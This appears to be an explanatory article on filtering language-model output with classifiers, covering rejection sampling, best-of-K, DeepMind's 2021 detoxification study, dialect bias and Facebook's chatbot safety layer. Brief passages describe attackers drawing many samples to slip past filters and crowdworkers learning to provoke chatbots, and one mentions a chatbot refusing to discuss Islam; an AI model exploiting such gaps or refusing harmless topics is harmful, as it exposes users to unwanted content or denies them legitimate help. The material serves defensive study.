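# Filtering language model output with classifiers and curation models, and what it does to controllability

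## What filtering a model's output means, and what counts as control

Output filtering is meant to stop a language model's unwanted text from reaching readers. The developer leaves the language model unchanged and adds a second model, a filter classifier, which scores each text the first one produces and decides whether to show it. Developers use these filters against content such as slurs, threats, sexual material and instructions for crimes. Much of the need for them comes from how language models learn. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (Kucharavy, Schillaci and colleagues, 2023) explains that a model generates text similar to its training data, and that a crawl of the internet contains plenty of text users do not want reproduced.

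A system can use a score to block a text, to sample again until a text passes, or to pick the best of several candidates. A scoring model used to pick among candidates is a curation model. How a system uses the score has a large effect on its controllability, which is how reliably a developer or user can get the output they specify. This includes getting content they want as well as keeping other content out, and a filter can be good at keeping content out but of little help in producing what they want.

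### How a language model produces a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The knight drew his", the token "sword" might get 0.7 and "breath" 0.1, with tens of thousands of others sharing the rest. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Since each step gives the probability of one token in the light of everything before it, the probability of a whole text x is the product of the steps:

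p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The model is therefore both a device for producing texts and a probability distribution over all possible texts. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) bases its analysis of filtering on this dual view. The distribution depends on the prompt, the text with which the user starts the model off. Any particular paragraph has a minute probability, but what matters for a filter is the total probability of all the unwanted texts, which on some prompts is most of the distribution.

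A generation is one text drawn from this distribution. How the program picks each token is a separate choice, and Kucharavy and colleagues describe the usual options. Always taking the most probable token tends to end in nonsense, and without randomness a second draw only repeats the first. Top-k sampling picks at random among the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling picks at random among the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a set total, such as 0.9. Any token the sampling rule excludes has probability zero, so no later filter can restore it.

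### From labelled texts to a threshold

To build a filter classifier, a developer collects texts, has people or another model mark each one as acceptable or unacceptable, and trains a model to predict the marks. Ideally the texts are outputs of the model being filtered, but developers often start with existing data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind fine-tuned BERT, a language model built to analyse text rather than write it, on online comments that annotators had rated for toxicity. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The target for each comment was the fraction of annotators who called it toxic, so if three in ten did, the target was 0.3. The training penalty was cross-entropy, which grows logarithmically as the classifier gives the label a lower probability, and so penalises confident mistakes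 most.

The classifier reached 96.8% accuracy on held-out comments. High accuracy alone doesn't show that a classifier catches unwanted text, because one that accepted every text would be 95% accurate if 5% of texts were unwanted.

To turn the score into a decision, the developer chooses a threshold and rejects every text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold lets fewer unwanted texts through (false negatives) but rejects more acceptable ones (false positives), and raising it does the reverse. Welbl and colleagues used a strict threshold of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

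Some classifiers can hardly be adjusted by moving their threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards, as filter classifiers around a language model are now called. One outputs only a label, and the other writes out its reasoning before the verdict. The label-only guard had usable scores, with an average gap of 4.3% between its confidence and its accuracy. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores close to zero or one. Production guards need a low false-positive rate to avoid blocking harmless traffic. When false positives were limited to 1%, the reasoning guard's recall, the share of harmful items it catches, fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

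Even a smooth score does not settle what should count as unwanted. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, had annotators grade 4,000 test items into five tiers of severity, then tested existing guards against a strict, a moderate and a loose definition of unsafe, choosing a new threshold for each. Qwen3Guard, a guard from Alibaba's Qwen family of models, did best on prompts under the strict definition, but its F1 score (one number that combines misses and false alarms) fell by 19.2% under the loose one. This is probably because a classifier trained only to separate safe from unsafe learns little about how severe a text is, so changing its threshold does not make it match a different definition. Ding and colleagues trained their own model to give a severity score from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20, 40 and 60. Severity is hard to judge, though, and the language model that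 drafted their labels agreed with the human annotators on only 63.2% of the responses.

### Blocking, redrawing and choosing

The simplest filter blocks a rejected text and shows the reader an error message or nothing. Rejection sampling discards the text and samples another until one passes. Best-of-K sampling draws K texts, scores them all and keeps the one with the best score. Welbl and colleagues combined the last two methods. Their system drew up to four continuations and showed the first that scored below the toxicity threshold. If none did, it showed the least toxic of the four, so a reader could still see a text that the classifier had rejected.

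Rejection sampling has an exact description. Let a(x) be 1 for every text that the classifier accepts and 0 for the rest. The acceptance rate Z is the sum of p(x)·a(x) over all texts, in other words the chance that a single draw passes. The filtered system then samples from

p(x | accepted) = p(x) · a(x) / Z

This is ordinary conditional probability. The probability of each rejected text drops to zero, and that of each accepted text rises by the same factor, 1/Z. If p(x) was already zero, it stays at zero, so a filter cannot produce a text that the model would never have written. Filtering also preserves the relative odds of the texts it accepts. Kim and colleagues give the example of two sentences about where people first cultivated potatoes. If the original model makes "South America" 100 times as likely as "Africa", and both sentences pass, the filtered system does too. Filtering leaves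 the model's information about potatoes intact, and it does not correct mistakes that the classifier does not test for.

The same Z fixes the cost. Each draw passes with probability Z, so the expected number of draws is 1/Z. It also fixes how far the filtered system has moved from the original model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one over the texts that the new system produces. Here that ratio is 1/Z for every accepted text, so the average is simply

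shift = ln(1/Z) = −ln Z

Kim and colleagues prove that no other distribution confined to accepted texts is closer to the original than the one rejection sampling produces. But rejection sampling can take too many draws to be practical. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) points out that the number of draws grows exponentially with the shift. Rejecting half of all generations means a shift of 0.69 and two draws on average, while rejecting 99% means a shift of 4.6 and a hundred draws.

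A filter for a real requirement can reject almost everything a model writes. Kim and colleagues sampled 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and accepted only those that contained the string "amazing". The acceptance rate was about 0.0023, or one text in 435. In another test, a version of GPT-2 continued a story with a gloomy opening, and the result passed only if a sentiment classifier judged the last sentence very positive. This happened once in 200 draws. If nothing ever passes, the loop never ends, so working systems cap the number of attempts.

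Best-of-K has such a cap because it takes K draws on every prompt, easy or hard. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that its shift from the original model is at most ln K − (K−1)/K, which is 0.64 for K = 4. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The worse one is selected only if all K draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2ᴷ. But if 90% of a model's generations on some prompt are unwanted, four draws will all be unwanted about 66% of the time, and even a perfect scorer will have no acceptable output to choose. Rejection sampling would eventually produce one, but the number of draws it would need can't be known in advance.

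Best-of-K also has the side effect of changing the relative odds of acceptable texts, which a plain filter leaves unchanged. It favours the texts that the scorer rates highest, and this effect grows with K.

### One filter on two prompts

Suppose a classifier misses 2% of unwanted texts and rejects 25% of acceptable ones. These rates are made up for the arithmetic; measured rates appear later, in the discussion of Redwood Research's attempt to build a filter that never misses an injury. Suppose also that 5% of the model's generations are unwanted on an ordinary prompt, and 90% are unwanted on another prompt, such as one that sets up a violent scene.

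| | 5% unwanted | 90% unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted and accepted | 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 | 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018 |
| Acceptable and accepted | 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.7125 | 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.075 |
| Acceptance rate Z | 0.71 | 0.093 |
| Expected draws, 1/Z | 1.4 | about 11 |
| Shift, −ln Z | 0.34 | 2.4 |
| Unwanted share of the texts shown | about 0.14% | about 19% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. It divides the odds of unwanted to acceptable text by 37.5 (0.75/0.02), so odds of 1 to 19 become negligible, while odds of 9 to 1 become roughly 1 to 4. If 99% of the model's output were unwanted, nearly three quarters of what passes would be too. A filter therefore works least well on prompts where the model tends to produce unwanted text, which are the prompts people install filters to handle.

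The outcome also depends on what the system does after a rejection. If it blocks, then on the second prompt 1.8% of requests end in an unwanted text, 7.5% in an acceptable one, and 90.7% in no text. If it redraws until something passes, about 19% of requests end in an unwanted text, because every further draw is another chance for the classifier to miss. Redrawing therefore exposes users to about ten times as much unwanted text as blocking does, even though it looks kinder to them. A user who presses "retry" after each block until a text passes faces the same 19% rate.

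The arithmetic is valid only if the classifier's error rates are the same for every prompt. They may not be, because an unusual prompt can produce kinds of text that were rare among the labelled examples. Measurements by Welbl and colleagues are consistent with this. With their filter on, they generated 25 continuations of each prompt and scored them with a separate toxicity classifier. At least one continuation counted as toxic for 5% of the non-toxic prompts and 31% of the toxic ones. Their limit of four draws must account for part of the difference, since the system still outputs a text when all four draws fail the filter.

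### Other places to intervene

An output filter acts after the model has generated text, but a developer can also intervene earlier. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) classes content filtering, whether of training data or of outputs, as a narrow intervention, which a developer can usually add without rebuilding the rest of the pipeline. Training-data filtering removes unwanted documents from the text that a model learns from. This changes p(x) itself for every prompt, but changing the filtering rule later means training again. Fine-tuning changes p(x) with less computation, but it never reduces a token's probability to zero, so, as Kim and colleagues stress, any text that was possible before remains possible. At the decoding step, where the program picks tokens, a developer can ban certain tokens or steer the model's internal state away from toxic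 text. Banning tokens guarantees their absence, but the resulting text may make less sense. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model that cannot use the word "malaria" can still begin a sentence about mosquitoes raising the risk of something, and must then finish it with another word. A filter on whole texts would have made such openings rarer. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that enforcing a rule token by token distorts the model's distribution, while rejection sampling preserves it but wastes computation. Developers can also combine these methods. When Kim and colleagues first trained Gemma-2B towards the filtered distribution and then kept the filter at the end, the acceptance rate for "amazing" rose from 0.0023 to 0.416.

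### Four questions about control

People who say that a filter gives them control over a model may mean different things. They may be referring to whether the system can keep certain content out, whether it can produce the content they want, or how reliably it does either. They may also be referring to who chooses the filter's setting, which could be the model's developer, the deployer who builds a product on the model, or the user.

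In theory, filters keep content out better than fine-tuning does, because strict rejection sampling gives any rejected text a probability of zero. But this guarantee covers only what the classifier rejects, which may not match what people object to. Kim and colleagues concede that their method can still produce undesirable text when the filter misjudges it. Filtering also leaves the underlying model unchanged, so anyone who can run it without the filter can sample from the original distribution p(x).

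Getting a model to produce particular content is harder than blocking content. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, distinguish what a model can produce from what a user can get it to produce, which they call steerability. They sampled images from text-to-image models, showed each image to a person and gave that person five attempts at a prompt that would reproduce it. Although the model had already produced each image, annotators found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory, and the fifth attempt was closer than the first in only 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. A smaller study with language models had similar results. A filter that only rejects text shrinks the set of texts a model can produce and gives the user no new way to get the one they want. Vafa and colleagues also note that a model with only one possible output would be perfectly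 steerable but useless. Similarly, a low rate of unwanted text is poor evidence of control unless we also know how much acceptable text the filter removed.

A filter's reliability depends on which prompts are counted. The 0.14% and the 19% in the example come from the same filter, and an average over ordinary traffic would be close to the lower figure and hide the higher one. Reliability also depends on whether anyone is looking for the filter's gaps. Beirami and colleagues mention that attackers have used best-of-K to get around a model's restrictions, drawing many generations and keeping one that breaks them. Even a small chance of a miss on each draw adds up when an attacker can draw many times.

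François and colleagues observe that most closed models, which their owners serve over the internet, come with some built-in safety mechanisms such as content filters, whereas deployers of open models have to assemble their own. Filters also differ in how finely a deployer can adjust them. Qwen3Guard labels some content "controversial", and a deployer can only choose between a strict mode that treats all of it as unsafe and a loose mode that treats all of it as safe. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform where each request can specify its own forbidden categories and a sensitivity between 0 and 1. The product's administrators control these settings, so a homework app and a publisher of crime fiction can run the same model differently, but this does not by itself help a novelist who is using the homework app.

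## DeepMind's 2021 comparison of filtering the training data and filtering the output

Welbl and colleagues compared their output filter with filtering the same model's training data, with a method that steers the model as it generates text, and with all three combined. They measured how much toxic text remained and how much each method weakened the model's general ability and its handling of minority groups and dialects.

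### One model, three interventions

The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. DeepMind trained it on C4, a collection of about 365 million web documents. C4 was already fairly clean because its makers had removed pages containing words from a list of profanities, insults and slurs. Only 0.6% of its documents scored 0.5 or more on Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, compared with 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents.

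Perspective API is a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. A program sends it a short text, and its classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the text is to be toxic. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

Welbl and colleagues used these scores to make three smaller versions of C4. They removed every document that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the collection, and trained a new model on each version. These thresholds are very strict, since the researchers consider 0.7 to 0.9 advisable for moderating comments. The strictest one discarded more than three quarters of C4 to address a problem that affected fewer than one document in a hundred. Trying another threshold would have meant training another model, which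 took about five days on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips.

The output filter sampled up to four continuations and scored them with a BERT classifier. The researchers didn't use Perspective here because they planned to grade the results with it, and using the same classifier for both would have made the filter look better than it was. They did use Perspective for the data filters because it matched the final test most closely, which gave data filtering a small advantage in the comparison.

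The steering method was PPLM ("plug and play language models"), which Dathathri and colleagues published in 2020. It uses a small classifier that predicts toxicity from the model's internal state, the numbers the model computes to predict the next token. Before each token, PPLM adjusts those numbers in the direction that lowers the predicted toxicity, while a second term keeps the model's predictions close to what they would have been without the adjustment. Welbl and colleagues repeated the adjustment 15 times per token, which was so slow that they tested PPLM on 10,000 prompts instead of the 100,000 they used for the other methods.

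### How much toxic text remained

The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that Gehman and colleagues released in 2020. It contains 100,000 sentence openings from the web, each labelled toxic or non-toxic. The model writes 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each opening, and Perspective scores them. The benchmark has two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. The probability of toxicity is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores above 0.5. The table gives the probability of toxicity.

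| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Data filter, threshold 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Data filter, threshold 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Data filter, threshold 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Output filter and PPLM | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Output filter and strictest data filter | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
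| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The output filter reduced toxicity more than the strictest data filter, although it drew at most four samples and used a different classifier from the one used to score the results. Removing toxic documents from the training data clearly helped, but the model could still produce toxic text when a prompt led it to.

These figures count a prompt if any of its 25 continuations is toxic, so they are much higher than the share of continuations that were toxic. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk, figures of 0.87, 0.41, 0.31 and 0.08 would mean that about 8%, 2%, 1.5% and 0.3% of continuations were toxic. Prompts differ, so the true shares are higher, but the ratios give a rough idea of how the filters combine. The strictest data filter cuts toxic continuations by a factor of about four, the output filter by about five, and the two together by more than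 twenty. Data filtering helps the output filter by making the model produce less unwanted text.

Welbl and colleagues also had people rate 300 continuations for each setting, with at least three ratings per text. The average human ratings mostly fell along with the automatic scores, so the methods did reduce what people consider toxic. The raters agreed only moderately, and their instructions didn't specify whether sarcasm, quoted abuse or rudeness towards Nazis should count as toxic.

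### Why most of the remaining alarms were false

After strong filtering, human raters often disagreed with Perspective's highest toxicity scores, judging most continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. When the strictest data filter and the output filter were both used, the continuations above 0.75 included a description of a Belgian-style ale (0.90) and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons (0.95).

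Part of the explanation is that filtering leaves far less toxic text to find, so a larger share of the texts flagged by the grading classifier is harmless, even though the classifier is as good as before. Suppose a hypothetical classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. When 8% of all texts are toxic, about 87% of the flagged texts are toxic. When filtering has reduced the toxic share to 0.3%, only about 19% of the flagged texts are toxic.

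The classifier also reacts to particular words. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unfiltered model's continuations, and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. For the model with the strictest data filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the continuations above 0.5. The figure for "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations and judged about a third of them harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear. Once the training data has been strictly filtered, a developer who keeps lowering the automatic score may mostly be removing mentions of gay people and Muslims.

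### What data filtering cost the model

The strictest data filter made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The usual measure is loss, the average of −ln p over all the tokens in a text someone else wrote, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token that actually comes next. Lower is better. On C4 the unfiltered model had a loss of 2.37, which corresponds to a probability of about 9% for the right token. The model with the strictest data filter did about as well as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of its size.

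Loss rose most on the documents that Perspective scored as most toxic, by 0.9 (34%), but it also rose by 0.17 (7%) on the least toxic ones. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a word from a long passage of context, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The small unfiltered model, a third of the size, scored 41.9%. Models trained with the milder data filters scored 48.5% and 43.9%.

It is hard to tell how much of this loss of ability came from the kind of text the filter removed and how much from having less text. Welbl and colleagues saw no sign that the models were overfitting, or memorising their smaller training sets. But they don't report training a model on a random 22% of C4, which would have separated the two effects.

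Filtering the data also made the model slightly less able to recognise toxicity. The PPLM classifier, which works from the model's internal state, had an F1 score of 0.78 on the unfiltered model and 0.73 on the strictly filtered one. This matters for methods that ask a language model to check its own output, which rely on the model having learned what toxic text looks like. A later section covers subsequent experiments on training data that examined this trade-off more closely.

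An output filter has none of these drawbacks because it doesn't change the model, but it needs more computation, up to four times as much per text in this study. None of the methods made the writing much worse. Human ratings of the continuations' comprehensibility, grammar and consistency stayed within four percentage points of the original model's.

### Minority groups and dialects

Filtering the training data worsened the model's predictions more for some groups of people than for others. Welbl and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of different ethnic backgrounds. The unfiltered model had nearly the same loss on sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412), but data filtering raised it more for the women. Among the ethnic groups, the unfiltered model had the lowest loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised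 loss the most for that group.

The results for dialect were similar. The researchers compared tweets in African-American English with tweets in the English more typical of white Americans. The unfiltered model already predicted the tweets in African-American English less well (a loss of 5.53 against 4.77), probably because the dialect appears in only about 0.07% of C4's documents. Filtering the training data widened the gap. Perspective scored 27.9% of these tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the others, so a filter based on its scores will tend to remove more of the dialect.

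When the researchers used these tweets as prompts, Perspective rated the unfiltered model's continuations of African-American tweets as more toxic, with a probability of toxicity of 0.72, against 0.59 for the other tweets. Human raters saw almost no difference, with average scores of 0.11 and 0.10. They rated only 100 texts per setting, but their scores suggest that much of the gap came from the classifier.

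Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested the same problem on a medium-sized GPT-2 and included output filtering. Their filter drew ten continuations and kept the least toxic. They compared it with PPLM, fine-tuning on non-toxic text, and GeDi, another steering method. Crowdworkers chose between the original model's and a detoxified model's continuations of the first half of a tweet. Every method reduced toxicity, but with every method the continuations strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in African-American English. In one example, a prompt in the dialect was about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, and the filtered system continued with a passage about being in heaven.

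Xu and colleagues blame the labelled data that all four methods share. Annotators who don't know the dialect tend to mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also names minority groups, so a classifier learns to treat the names as evidence of toxicity. An output filter trained on such labels rejects harmless texts about these groups or in the dialect, and the user sees an evasive or irrelevant reply. Xu and colleagues mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

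Some communities have reclaimed slurs and use them in a friendly way among themselves. A language model belongs to no community, and Welbl and colleagues think it unsafe for a model to use such words even where a person could, though they accept that some applications would call for a different rule. This is a reason for a filter to reject some of the dialect's vocabulary, but not to treat its grammar as offensive.

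### How a biased output filter can look harmless

The loss figures above show the bias of data filtering, but Welbl and colleagues prove with a short argument that loss can show almost nothing about the bias of an output filter.

In the earlier formula for rejection sampling, a(x) was 1 for a text that the classifier accepts and 0 for one that it rejects. Replace the 0 with a small positive number ε, so that a rejected text still gets through with probability ε. This guarantees that the loop eventually ends. ε is the lowest chance of acceptance that any single text can have, whereas the acceptance rate Z is the share of all generations that pass. Since a(x) is never below ε and Z is never above 1, the filtered system gives a text x the probability

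p(x) · a(x) / Z ≥ ε · p(x)

Loss per token is minus the logarithm of a text's probability, divided by its length n. Taking logarithms on both sides and dividing by n gives

loss after filtering ≤ loss before filtering − (1/n) ln ε

So the filter can never raise the loss per token by more than −(1/n) ln ε, whatever the classifier rejects.

If ε = 10⁻⁸ and a text has 100 tokens, −ln ε is 18.4, and the loss per token rises by at most 0.18. Suppose the classifier is so biased that it rejects every text that mentions a female actor. Each such text gets through once in a hundred million tries, so readers would practically never see one. Yet on 100-token texts about female actors, the loss would rise only from about 3.41 to at most 3.6. The filter imposes its penalty once per document, and averaging over the tokens makes it look small. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴, a ten-thousandfold increase, only halves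 the bound. If ε is exactly zero, the loss on a rejected text is infinite, but no reader could tell that filter from the one with ε = 10⁻⁸.

The strictest data filter raised loss by almost the same amount, 0.17, on the least toxic documents in C4, because the model had become somewhat worse at writing ordinary text. Here, the increase could instead come from a system that never mentions half of all actors.

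Welbl and colleagues estimated that choosing the best of four samples raised loss by at most 0.09 to 0.13 for each gender and ethnic group they tested. Because of the bound, these small and similar figures are weak evidence that the filter treats the groups alike. Xu and colleagues left output filtering out of their tests of perplexity (the exponential of the loss) because the filter acts after the model has assigned its probabilities. Their human ratings of continuations are better evidence of what an output filter does to minority dialects.

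The researchers extend the warning to data filters. If a model reproduced its training distribution perfectly, filtering its output and training a second model on what passes would amount to filtering the original data, and the second model would inherit the same hidden bias. So although a large difference in loss between groups is a sign of bias, a small difference doesn't prove that the model is fair.

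### Steering compared with filtering

PPLM, GeDi and DExperts all change the probabilities of tokens while the model is writing. GeDi, by Krause and colleagues (2020), combines the main model's probabilities with those of a second, smaller language model that has learned from text with known labels. DExperts, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses two small models, one fine-tuned on wanted text and one on unwanted text. It multiplies the main model's probability for each token by a ratio and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

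new probability ∝ p(token) · (p⁺(token) / p⁻(token))^α

Here p⁺ is a token's probability under the model of wanted text, p⁻ is its probability under the model of unwanted text, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. If p⁺ is 0.02 and p⁻ is 0.10, then at α = 1 the token's probability falls to a fifth of its original value before rescaling. The same rule raises the probability of tokens that are more typical of wanted text.

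Steering can therefore encourage wanted content as well as keep out unwanted content. Researchers have used PPLM and GeDi to make text more positive or negative in sentiment, as well as less toxic. An output filter can also select for a wanted quality, but only from what the model generates, and the happy ending to a gloomy story came up once in 200 draws. A steering method can make each step towards a happy ending more likely, so the first or second attempt may succeed.

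But steering gives weaker guarantees and tends to distort the text. On toxic prompts, PPLM reduced the probability of toxicity only from 0.87 to 0.76, far less than the output filter did, and used more computation per token. Stronger steering also makes the model worse for some users. The original GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on African-American English that it had on the white-aligned equivalent, and Xu and colleagues measured a ratio of almost 400 with GeDi at high strength. Perplexities were close to infinite at GeDi's default strength of 30, so they used 0.3 for their main tests. Even at that strength, more than 80% of their annotators found its continuations less relevant than the original model's.

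Newer experiments on somewhat larger models also give mixed results. *UniDetox* (2025) tests several detoxification methods on models with around 7 billion parameters and finds that DExperts works poorly on one of them, OPT-6.7B, and better on the others. This comparison favours the rival method that *UniDetox* proposes, which is fine-tuning on specially generated text. Even so, a developer who moves a steering method to a new model should expect to test it again.

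Steering can also work against the bias that it caused in 2021. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models of 14 to 70 billion parameters tend to continue in standard English when the user has written in the dialect. The researchers found a direction in the models' internal state that corresponds to dialect. Pushing the models along it improved the match with the user's dialect about twice as much as the best alternative they tried, among them prompting and a light form of fine-tuning. A filter could do this only if the model already wrote in the dialect often enough to provide outputs to choose from. However, *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) cites a recent study in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote mainstream English. For them, a model that understands the dialect may be more useful than one that writes it.

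### Toxicity classifiers since 2021

The 2021 paper measured these trade-offs on models of at most 1.4 billion parameters that continued a text and had no training in following instructions, so its exact numbers are a poor guide to what a current system would produce. The problem of bias in the classifiers is less outdated than the models.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters that developers use to clean training data, and 13 of them were more likely to remove African-American English than mainstream white English. They also found that C4's block list lowered the dialect's share of documents from 0.11% to 0.07% and made some grammatical features rarer than others. But the list also removed many texts that native speakers of the dialect considered unsuitable for a model to write, so dropping it would bring those texts back.

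Curation models have a related problem. A reward model is a curation model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models match human preferences about 4% less often on text in African-American English, and often score the dialect lower than its mainstream equivalent. A system that keeps the best of K responses would then tend to discard responses in the dialect even when they are inoffensive.

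Commercial filters both flag harmless text and miss hateful text. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five moderation services between March and August 2024. On a set of short, explicit posts, Perspective flagged 42.3% of the harmless ones. On a set of mostly machine-written insults that avoid slurs, it flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. No single threshold would fix both errors. Google's own moderation service did worst. It flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, though only half of the 400 were toxic.

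Language models now do much of this work, and the problem is smaller but remains. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested whether five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current guard models, could tell hateful texts from harmless ones with similar wording in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the systems did worse than individual native speakers. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and Hindi in Latin script, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew as the systems improved. The study is a preprint, and two of its three authors work for a company, Tuteliq, but it used public test sets that others can run.

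Perspective API's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February 2026, so as of October 2026 only existing users still have access. Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to another tool.

The closure also affects how far the 2021 results can be trusted. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service, and list Welbl and colleagues' paper among the 29 that used it to filter training data. They mainly object that researchers often used the same classifier to filter the data and to score the resulting model, so the scores could not reveal the classifier's mistakes. Welbl and colleagues partly avoided this with a separate BERT filter and human ratings, which is how they discovered the false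 positives. But the BERT filter was trained on a dataset of comments that Jigsaw published, so its errors may resemble Perspective's.

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The 0.87 and the 0.31 therefore depend on which version of Perspective scored the texts in 2021. Hartmann, Tonneau and their co-authors have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million existing texts, but from January 2027 nobody will be able to use it to score a new model's output.

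## Chatbots that choose among candidate replies: Facebook's safety experiments and LaMDA

Filtering is harder for a chatbot than for the models in DeepMind's 2021 comparison, which only continued a piece of text. A chatbot needs something to say when the filter rejects its reply, and the person using it may be trying to provoke it. Facebook's researchers replaced a rejected reply with a change of subject. Google's LaMDA generated several replies and chose the best of those that passed its filter.

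### Facebook's safety layer

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) started with BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters that had been trained on Reddit conversations and then on friendlier ones written by crowdworkers. They wanted to make it less offensive without making it dull, since a bot could avoid offending anyone by always saying it doesn't know how to respond.

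Their separate safety layer was a classifier that checked the user's message and the bot's reply. If it flagged either one, the program discarded the reply and offered to talk about something else, picked at random from a list of 1,087 safe topics such as Cheetos and the musician Gary Numan. The researchers also tried a fixed apology, but people found the changes of subject more engaging.

The classifier's first training data came from Wikipedia comments and from short messages that crowdworkers had written or labelled. None of it showed a person trying to get a chatbot to misbehave, so the researchers paid crowdworkers to do that and collected 5,784 conversations with about 79,000 messages. Annotators marked about 40% of the messages as offensive, and a third of those came from the bots. Many workers began by swearing at the bot, which existing classifiers caught easily. When the researchers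 suggested asking open questions about sensitive topics instead, the workers used less offensive language themselves and got more of it from the bots.

The researchers also tried to build the safety layer into the chatbot. They ran the classifier over the training conversations, and wherever it flagged a message or the reply to it, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. A chatbot trained on the altered conversations should learn to change the subject without needing a classifier during use.

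To test safety, the researchers gave each system the same 180 provocative conversations to continue, and three people judged each reply. To test how engaging the systems were, they showed crowdworkers one conversation with the modified chatbot and one with plain BlenderBot, and asked which chatbot they would rather talk to at length. The last column of the table shows how often each system changed the subject in ordinary, friendly conversation.

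| System | Acceptable replies when provoked | Preferred to plain BlenderBot | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 55.0% | – | – |
| Separate classifier, first training data | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Separate classifier, provocations added | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a sensitive-topic classifier | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |
| Sensitive-topic classifier alone | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
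| Built in by fine-tuning | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Built in from the start of training | 68.3% | 45% | 0.0% |

The separate classifier scored 87.2%, compared with 75.6% for the same classifier built into the model by fine-tuning. A second built-in version, which used a classifier trained on more data, scored 78.3%. The separate classifier probably did better because it evaluates the actual reply, while a model trained on its classifications has only learned when to deflect.

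Adding the provocations to the training data made the classifier better at catching offensive replies and less likely to interrupt ordinary conversations. More relevant labels improved both at once, which changing the threshold usually can't do.

Among the systems in the table, only the one that used the sensitive-topic classifier alone showed a statistically significant difference in the engagingness test. The classifier steered the chatbot away from politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex, and people found the chatbot less engaging. But it also caught messages that the safety classifier wasn't designed to catch. In a set of conversations about these subjects, the safety classifier flagged fewer than one message in ten.

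The best classifier would probably score below 94.4% against a determined user. Crowdworkers had written the 180 conversations while attacking six other versions of the chatbot, none of which used that classifier. The researchers also found that workers became better at provoking a bot as a conversation went on, apparently because they learned its weaknesses, and nobody had a chance to do this with the best system. The test was also small, so the gap between 94.4% and 96.6% is about four conversations.

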